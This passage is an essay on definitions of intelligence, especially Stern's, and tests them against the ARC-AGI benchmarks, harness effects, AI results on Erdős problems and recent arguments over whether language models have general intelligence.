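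Goldfeder and colleagues argue, against Chollet, that an intelligence cannot be general "in a limited sense". This is an objection to the word "general", and his formula would work just as well under another name. They reply to such criticism that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that people are general may settle for imitating people. That is a fair reason to choose the goal carefully, but it does not make Chollet's measure any worse.

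Their own measure is less clear than they suggest. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn and keeps using it. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 points, and then earns a full point every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 points and the second has 36, but the second pulls ahead after turn 640. Which one adapts better depends on how long the test runs, and the speed of adaptation is undefined until someone sets the level of skill to reach. The same question arises with the two railway clerks, one quick and the other thorough.

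A system that has practised on similar tasks will also adapt quickly to the next one, so a comparison of speeds has to account for prior knowledge, as Chollet's formula does. And somebody has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions that depend on an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a system had met their own definition without a list of important tasks.

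### What the formulas keep of Stern's definition

Each proposal keeps some elements of Stern's definition and drops others.

| Proposal | General | New requirements | Adjustment by the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Kept, over all computable environments | Not required; built-in answers count in full | Not required; only the reward counts |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Kept, within a chosen set of tasks | Kept, as generalisation difficulty | Kept, as learning beyond what the system was given |
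| Wang's definition | No measure of breadth | Kept, as insufficient knowledge | Kept |
| Adaptivity Index | Kept, within a chosen set of tasks | Not required by the formula | In the definition but missing from the formula |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Replaced by "important" | Kept | Kept, as speed of adaptation |

Chollet's formula is the closest to Stern's definition overall. It gives no credit for a task that is already familiar, much as Stern gave none for mere recall. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the furthest from Stern's definition on this point. They considered an imaginary machine that succeeds everywhere by looking up answers in an unfeasibly large table, and said they would not care how it worked. Stern would have called that memory, and Chollet's formula would count the table as prior knowledge and give the machine a score close to zero.

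Stern also distinguished intelligence from will, but a measure based on rewards cannot separate the two. An agent that understands an environment perfectly but makes no effort to get rewards scores as low as one that understands nothing. Legg and Hutter accept this because, they argue, intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

None of the five keeps the word "consciously". Legg and Hutter argue that if consciousness improves performance, their formula already measures the improvement, and if it makes no difference, it is irrelevant to building capable machines. But Stern used the word mainly to exclude reflexes and unthinking habits, and a formula can do some of that without measuring awareness. Chollet counts a reflex as a prior and a habit as the result of experience, so his measure gives little credit for either.

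The person who took twenty mornings of pressing buttons at random to learn how to start a machine falls somewhere in between. By Chollet's measure, they have learned something but needed a lot of experience to do it. Someone with the same background who works out the right button on the first morning scores higher, whether or not they can explain how they did it.

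## Testing AI on unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC benchmarks

Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical substitute for his formula, which nobody can calculate. Each puzzle has its own rule, comes with only a few examples and requires no knowledge from school. If all test-takers start with the same small amount of useful knowledge, those who solve more puzzles should be better at adapting.

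ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, keeps some tasks secret and uses those for its official scores.

### Solving a grid puzzle

Each task has a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. There are no answer options, which removes the shortcut that networks used on the RAVEN matrices.

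The table shows a simplified version, with invented shapes, of a task that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

| | Shapes in the first grid, from top to bottom | Shapes in the second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red (2 cells), blue (6), green (3) | Blue |
| Example 2 | Green (3), red (5), yellow (6), blue (4) | Red, yellow |
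| Test | Blue (6), red (2), green (5), yellow (3) | ? |

In example 1 only the blue shape remains, so the rule might be to keep the blue shape, the largest one or the middle one. Example 2 rules out keeping the blue shape, because it disappears, and keeping only the largest, because two shapes remain. In both examples the top and bottom shapes disappear. Removing them from the test grid leaves the red and green shapes.

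Deleting the two smallest shapes would also fit both examples, but in the test grid it would wrongly leave blue and green. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed almost exactly this rule for the original task and produced the wrong grid.

To find the right rule, a test-taker needs the idea that touching cells of one colour form an object, and the ideas of top and bottom. Psychologists call such ideas core knowledge and think people have them from birth or soon after. Chollet tried to restrict ARC to this kind of knowledge, so that knowing more facts wouldn't help. He also kept 200 of the 1,000 original tasks hidden. These follow different rules from the published tasks, so a program can't solve them by remembering the published answers.

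### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the history of the earlier versions. In 2020, 913 teams competed on ARC-AGI-1. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In the following years, language models became much larger but still did badly. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights to the puzzles during the test.

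That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. Beger and colleagues put the human average at 64% on the published evaluation tasks, which are somewhat easier than the ones o3 faced.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its tasks combine several steps or rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and the foundation made sure that people could solve every one. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

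### Lookalike puzzles and changed symbols

A developer can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing them. The model invents new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so a hidden puzzle will often resemble one the model has practised.

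The foundation believes that something like this happened with the newest models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and the instructions did not mention ARC or the colour each number stood for. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. This shows that its training data included ARC material, but not how much that helped.

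Beger and colleagues tested the effect more directly by replacing the ten numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&" while keeping the puzzles the same. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Someone who had grasped the rules should do equally well whichever symbol stands for red. But this was a preliminary study of one model, and rows of punctuation may also be harder for it to read. On ARC-AGI-1, the model still solved most of what it had solved before, so familiarity with the numbers explains only part of its score.

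### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues belong to computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute. Their main study examined whether models that solve a puzzle have found the rule its designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* reported that people solved 91% of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 25%.

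In the new study, three stronger models had to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fit the examples, or wrong. The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

| | Grids correct | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
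| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

(The human accuracy is lower than in 2023 probably because this study counted only first attempts.)

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers did not come from the intended idea. In one task about above and below, it selected the colour with the largest code number, although that number was arbitrary. In another, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a pile and instead looked for the colour that filled its area least densely. Such rules can produce the right grid, but they fail when the colours are renumbered or the shapes change.

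A few examples always fit more than one rule, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake, and Beger and colleagues don't call these rules incorrect. The comparison with people also has weaknesses. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or unclear, and leaving those out raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. People saw coloured pictures, and they might have used the same numerical shortcuts if they had been given numbers. A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

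Scores can also be too low. When o3 received the tasks as pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. It often identified the rule but misread the size of the grid or put a shape in slightly the wrong place, much like the models that misread the images in Raven's matrices.

The three models are old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. But an accuracy score would not show whether newer models still use such rules, because accuracy is the same either way.

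### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In the public game s5i5, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured bars. The player has to discover what each cell does and which arrangement of bars completes the level. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

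The first level of a game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. A rule that worked on level 1 only by coincidence will therefore often fail later, so completing a game is better evidence of understanding than getting one grid right.

The designers excluded numerals, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. They considered two games probably too similar if they could find one program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also had a program press buttons at random. Outside the tutorials, it was not supposed to win a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

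The foundation then tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and an attempt typically took 7.4 minutes. The final set has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and were designed to differ from them.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It kept a game if at least two of the ten people finished every level, so the figure does not mean that a typical person could finish all 135. Many games had six or more successful players.

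### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed that level. Suppose *h* is 20.

| AI's actions | h ÷ a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.11 | 115% |
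| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky trick from inflating the result. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the cap last, as here.) An AI that doesn't finish a level gets zero for it. In official runs, the foundation stops an AI after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

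Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5, for a total of 15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and fails level 5 gets

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 47%

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10 ÷ 15 = 67% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), or about seven each rather than five, but the calculation works the same way.

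The number of actions measures the experience term in Chollet's formula quite directly. The score doesn't measure prior knowledge, so the foundation has to rely on the games being new. It also doesn't include thinking time or cost. The median is stricter than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who got stuck on the level.

### Results in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation had switched to the median player, and Opus 4.6 was first in its rescored table with 0.50%. The model's score had doubled although the model was the same, just as a person's IQ changes with the norm group.

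| Model | Date | Official score, same type of test setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% in between. The best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, while on ARC-AGI-1 it took more than four years to rise from 20% to above 60%.

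### The harness gap

GPT-6 Astra also has an official score of 99.9% on the same 55 semi-private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses older material when the record gets too long.

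| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

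OpenAI had already complained about the official setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own harness. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling in its title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark are not. He accepted that companies would use different settings, as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

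The case for the adapter is strong if the aim is to compare Astra with people. A person who has just worked out what a button does remembers the reasoning on the next move, and nobody would test people by erasing that memory each time. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and that only a common setup allows a fair comparison between companies. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%, while its 99.9% is better evidence of what it can do in these games when it keeps its reasoning from move to move.

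With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

Astra cost far more than the human testers, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received about $13 per attempted game and a $5 bonus for each success.

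### Searching, fitted harnesses and practice games

A program can sometimes win a game by trying everything. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many of those as it could. The squared score and the action limit now make this a poor strategy, but they don't penalise searching outside the game, because thinking and running code don't count as actions. In a third harness, which allowed Astra to run programs, it wrote its own model of a maze game with guards and patrols and searched for routes there. Such a search is useful only if Astra has first discovered how the game works, so this is less of a loophole than it appears.

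Engineers can also build their own understanding of the games into the harness. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. To demonstrate the problem further, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all public games by replaying human moves.

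For this reason, the foundation never lists results from the public games on its official leaderboard. But outside researchers generally can't get access to the private ones. *Schema*, *VISTA* and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of how much such added software contributes, all used the 25 public games. Keeping the private games secret protects the test but makes the official scores hard for others to check.

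Practice on lookalike puzzles is the hardest form of preparation to detect. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's high score on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, suggest a smaller improvement. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

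Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. One poor result on one game is weak evidence, and ARC-AGI-3's private games were meant to differ from anything public. Still, nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how many similar games their models have played, while Astra's human competitors had never seen the format before.

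### Saturation and AGI

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI claims that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3 by scoring 99.9%. This is true in the Provider Adapter, where no model could beat Astra's score by more than a tenth of a point. That includes the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports is first in a general ranking of models. The Standard harness still leaves room for progress, and the competition on the fully private games may too. ARC Prize plans to announce the competition results on 4 December 2026.

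ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that it said from the start that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and their small grids lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 games cover very few of those skills.

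This caution is consistent, but it exposes the series to the objection that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raised against CAPTCHA-like tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and when AI masters one version, the foundation builds another. Tests chosen this way will always show people ahead at first, whatever AI can do. The foundation says openly that it is measuring a moving gap. Each new version has also tested something specific that the last one did not, such as working out the goal without instructions.

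ARC Prize is considering whether its next benchmarks should test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Few members of the public could pass a test of either in a 90-minute session, so the foundation would need a different human baseline.

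## Do present AI systems meet Stern's definition?

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the ARC games in one harness and 99.9% in another. Anyone asking whether Astra adapts to new requirements must therefore first decide what counts as Astra. Stern defined intelligence as a capacity of an individual. When a child is tested, the individual is obvious, but with an AI system it could be the trained weights, the running model together with its harness and memory, or the training process that produced the weights.

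### One new problem, judged three ways

A mathematical problem that Astra solved in 2026 shows how much depends on this choice. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and colouring it means giving each point a colour so that joined points differ. Paul Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs in which any finite part can be coloured with two colours once a few lines are deleted. The number of deletions allowed grows very slowly with the size of the part. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that number grew. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that a pre-release version of Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough.

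The weights are a long list of fixed numbers. Astra solved this problem, number 74 in Bloom's catalogue, in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271 and with what look like three different arguments. The weights stayed the same throughout, so no success made the next one easier. Stern's word "capacity" covers abilities that someone isn't using at the moment, which is why a sleeping person is still intelligent. But unlike a person, the weights aren't changed by solving a problem, so by themselves they don't adjust to anything.

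The verdict is different for the running model and its harness, which, judged as a whole, met a demand that nobody had met before. The model could run commands, write and test code, start helper agents, keep notes and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and it could keep revising until a proof passed or the budget ran out. In the official run this took 15 hours.

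Four other leading models worked in the same harness with the same budget, and none of them solved this problem or any other in the set, which suggests that the harness did not do the adapting. In an earlier case, two people elicited a solution to a different open problem from GPT-5.4 Pro by prompting it. Their skill was not essential, because Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three models could later solve that problem in a standard harness at least some of the time.

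The training process is the only candidate that changes the weights. Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* explains that each time the model predicts the next word badly, a separate program, the optimiser, works out which weights to change and by how much. If a later training run includes the published proof of problem 74, the resulting model may reproduce it at once. The training process will then have adjusted to the problem, but the new model will only be recalling the proof, and Stern did not count recall as intelligence.

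Training is also more like evolution than like a person thinking. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, because the whole species evolved that skill. And engineers choose the data and the goals, so they do part of the adjusting.

| What is judged | What happened with problem 74 | Verdict |
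|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | They stayed the same through six solutions | Does not adjust |
| Running model with harness and memory | It worked on the problem until a proof passed | Adjusts, but keeps only what the harness saves |
| Training process | It can build the published proof into a later model | Adjusts lastingly, but slowly and under engineers' direction |

The running model is the fairest choice. Psychologists test a whole person, who may use pencil and paper and remembers the previous question.

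### In-context learning

A model whose weights don't change can still adjust to a new task by using information in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Suppose the input pairs "melin" with "nmeli" and "tavo" with "otav", and then gives "brusk". A model that continues with "kbrus" has picked up the rule of moving the last letter to the front.

This works because the network processes the examples and the question together, so the examples change the calculation that produces the answer. Training on ordinary text encourages the network to use earlier material, because the best guess for the next word in a novel often depends on something many pages back, such as a character's name. When a model reasons at length, its reasoning also becomes part of the input, so a failed attempt can influence the next one.

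It is less clear how much of this is learning. Moving a letter to the front is an old word game, so a model may use the examples only to identify which familiar rule to apply. GPT-5.2's scores dropped when researchers swapped the symbols in ARC puzzles, which suggests that its performance depends partly on familiarity. Still, Pintner required adaptation only to "relatively new" situations, and people also solve most new problems with methods they already have.

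The more obvious limit is that in-context learning doesn't outlast the conversation.

### Learning that lasts

A model can save notes and read them later, which works well for facts. This approach is less promising for skills, which people learn by practice and can rarely write down in full.

The alternative is to keep changing the weights after release. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried this in 2025 with a small language model, which wrote its own study material about a passage and then trained on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the passage in view, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason developers usually leave a released model's weights alone.

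The first half of Stern's definition, about adjusting one's thinking to new requirements, does not require learning to last. A person with severe amnesia can work out an unfamiliar puzzle and forget it by the afternoon. Such a person and a language model both do much worse under Colvin's definition, which depends on how far they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their surroundings. But the second half of Stern's definition mentions new "conditions of life", which go on for months. If the railway clerk had to study the new tariff from the beginning every morning, he might get every charge right, but it would be odd to say that he had adapted to his changed job. Present systems meet Stern's definition much better for single problems than for lasting changes.

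### Problems with no known answer

Problems that are "new" in Stern's sense are hard to find for a system trained on most of what people have published. Unsolved problems are a good test because there is no answer to recall. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures connected with Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each solution had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

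Every model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, for a total of five. One of the three was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, at age 18. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, all unsuccessful. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

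Requiring proofs in Lean may lower the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

A score of 3% is poor evidence against Astra's adaptability, because almost everyone would score zero and Stern did not mean that almost everyone lacks intelligence. The two successes are more informative, because Astra could not have memorised the answers. It could still have combined known methods in a new way, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that experts will need time to judge how original the ideas are. Originality matters a great deal to mathematicians but less for Stern's definition, which requires new problems but not new methods.

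The set is already less new than it was. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved many of the Erdős problems at once. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone. Later models may be trained on these proofs, so Epoch plans to exclude from each model's test any problem solved before that model's training data ends.

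OpenAI's collection covers much more of mathematics than Epoch's test, but it is harder to evaluate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, without the prompts. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors.

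Every task in the benchmark is to prove or disprove a mathematical statement, so even a perfect score would not show that a system's intelligence is general. The benchmark also measures only problem solving, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Stern would have accepted this second limit, because he distinguished intelligence from genius.

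### Research without an answer key

In mathematics, Lean can verify with certainty whether the system has succeeded, but most new situations have no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a further budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

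The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

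How the agents failed is more relevant to Stern's definition than the grades, since most people couldn't write an acceptable paper either. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept to the same unpromising approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers ran over the page limit.

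So the agents adjusted well when a machine crashed, but badly when they needed to change their ideas in light of the evidence. Changing ideas is much closer to what Stern meant by adjusting one's thinking. The agents had been told what was wrong, as had the clerk who kept using the old codes.

The study is small, though, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they were unlikely to be specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, and Astra came out later.

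### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher and data scientist David Danks. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim in 2023, when there was much less evidence for it.

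Erika Johnson, writing for the university, summarises the four professors' case that general intelligence requires both breadth, or abilities in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in them. The professors sort the evidence into three tiers by how demanding it is. The lowest requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. The professors hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly any human reaches the third.

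They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people do not meet either. Nobody knows everything, so a general intelligence does not need to be perfect. People have false memories, so making false statements does not disqualify a model. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesised speech, so intelligence does not require an able body.

These replies are good, and they make it hard to deny that present systems have breadth. But the tiers describe what a system can do, while Stern's definition concerns how it copes with what it has not done before. A model could reach the expert tier partly by training on an enormous number of solved examples, as the professors' critics maintain. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI the same way, separating AI that can do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. Evidence like the proof of problem 74 would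 therefore help the professors' case more than another exam result. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the professors, objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term for which people set very different requirements.

### Feser's objection

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the claim altogether. He first criticises the professors' definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He argues that this is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, just as pyrite satisfies a definition of gold as a yellow metal. Finally, he argues that a definition should state what intelligence itself is, whereas mathematics and science are things that intelligence makes possible.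 Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

This last complaint would also apply to Stern's definition, and it is close to Spearman's. The answer is again that a definition by function can be useful without explaining the inner workings.

Feser's main argument, which doesn't depend on definitions, is that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters well can produce sensible sentences without grasping the concept. A stage magician's tricks can get better without becoming real magic, because they are still sleight of hand. Likewise, he argues, more data would only make the program's imitation more convincing.

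The comparison with magic is circular. We know that sleight of hand cannot produce real magic, but nobody has a comparable account of how meaning arises in people, whose brain cells also respond only to physical signals. One of Feser's readers asks in a comment how people learn meaning if they receive only sounds, sights and other people's behaviour. Whether an imitation is equivalent to the real thing also depends on what it imitates, since a simulated proof that passes every check is a proof, while a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

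This shows that Feser's conclusion is compatible with any behaviour, but it doesn't refute him, because he could answer that the proof has meaning only for the mathematicians who read it. If he is right, no system meets Stern's definition, because none has any "thinking" to adjust. But then no test could show this, and we would still need a word for the difference between Astra and the Perl program that took IQ tests.

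In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the statistician William Briggs argues that code only follows a script, so any intelligence in it belongs to the people who wrote it. This describes the Perl program fairly but fits Astra poorly, because no one had found the solution to problem 74, so no programmer could have written it into a script.

### Uneven failures

Mitchell objects that AI systems can solve very hard problems and still fail easy ones, whereas a person who has one skill often has similar ones. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190, but several models did much worse on questions like this than on the originals. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in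 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

A pupil who can do the sum might sometimes get it wrong, but rarely because of a detail about the size of the fruit. The professors' reply that people make mistakes too doesn't account for this difference. If a small change in wording makes a system fail, it may never have had the ability that its earlier answers seemed to show.

One better reply is that the models in the Apple experiments are old by now, so their results on the kiwi problem can't be used to predict how Astra would do. How uneven a system's abilities look also depends on whose order of difficulty one uses. A machine that studied people might be baffled that they can recognise a face in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Stern accepted that intelligence could be stronger in some areas than others, but his definition excludes a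 system that adapts in only a few fields. Present evidence doesn't settle how far that describes the systems of 2026, because the best tests of adaptation are in puzzles, mathematics and software.

Mitchell's practical advice applies either way. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends testing AI with the methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, which also can't be relied on to describe their own abilities. An experimenter would change one feature of a task at a time, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans, and check whether the system still succeeds.

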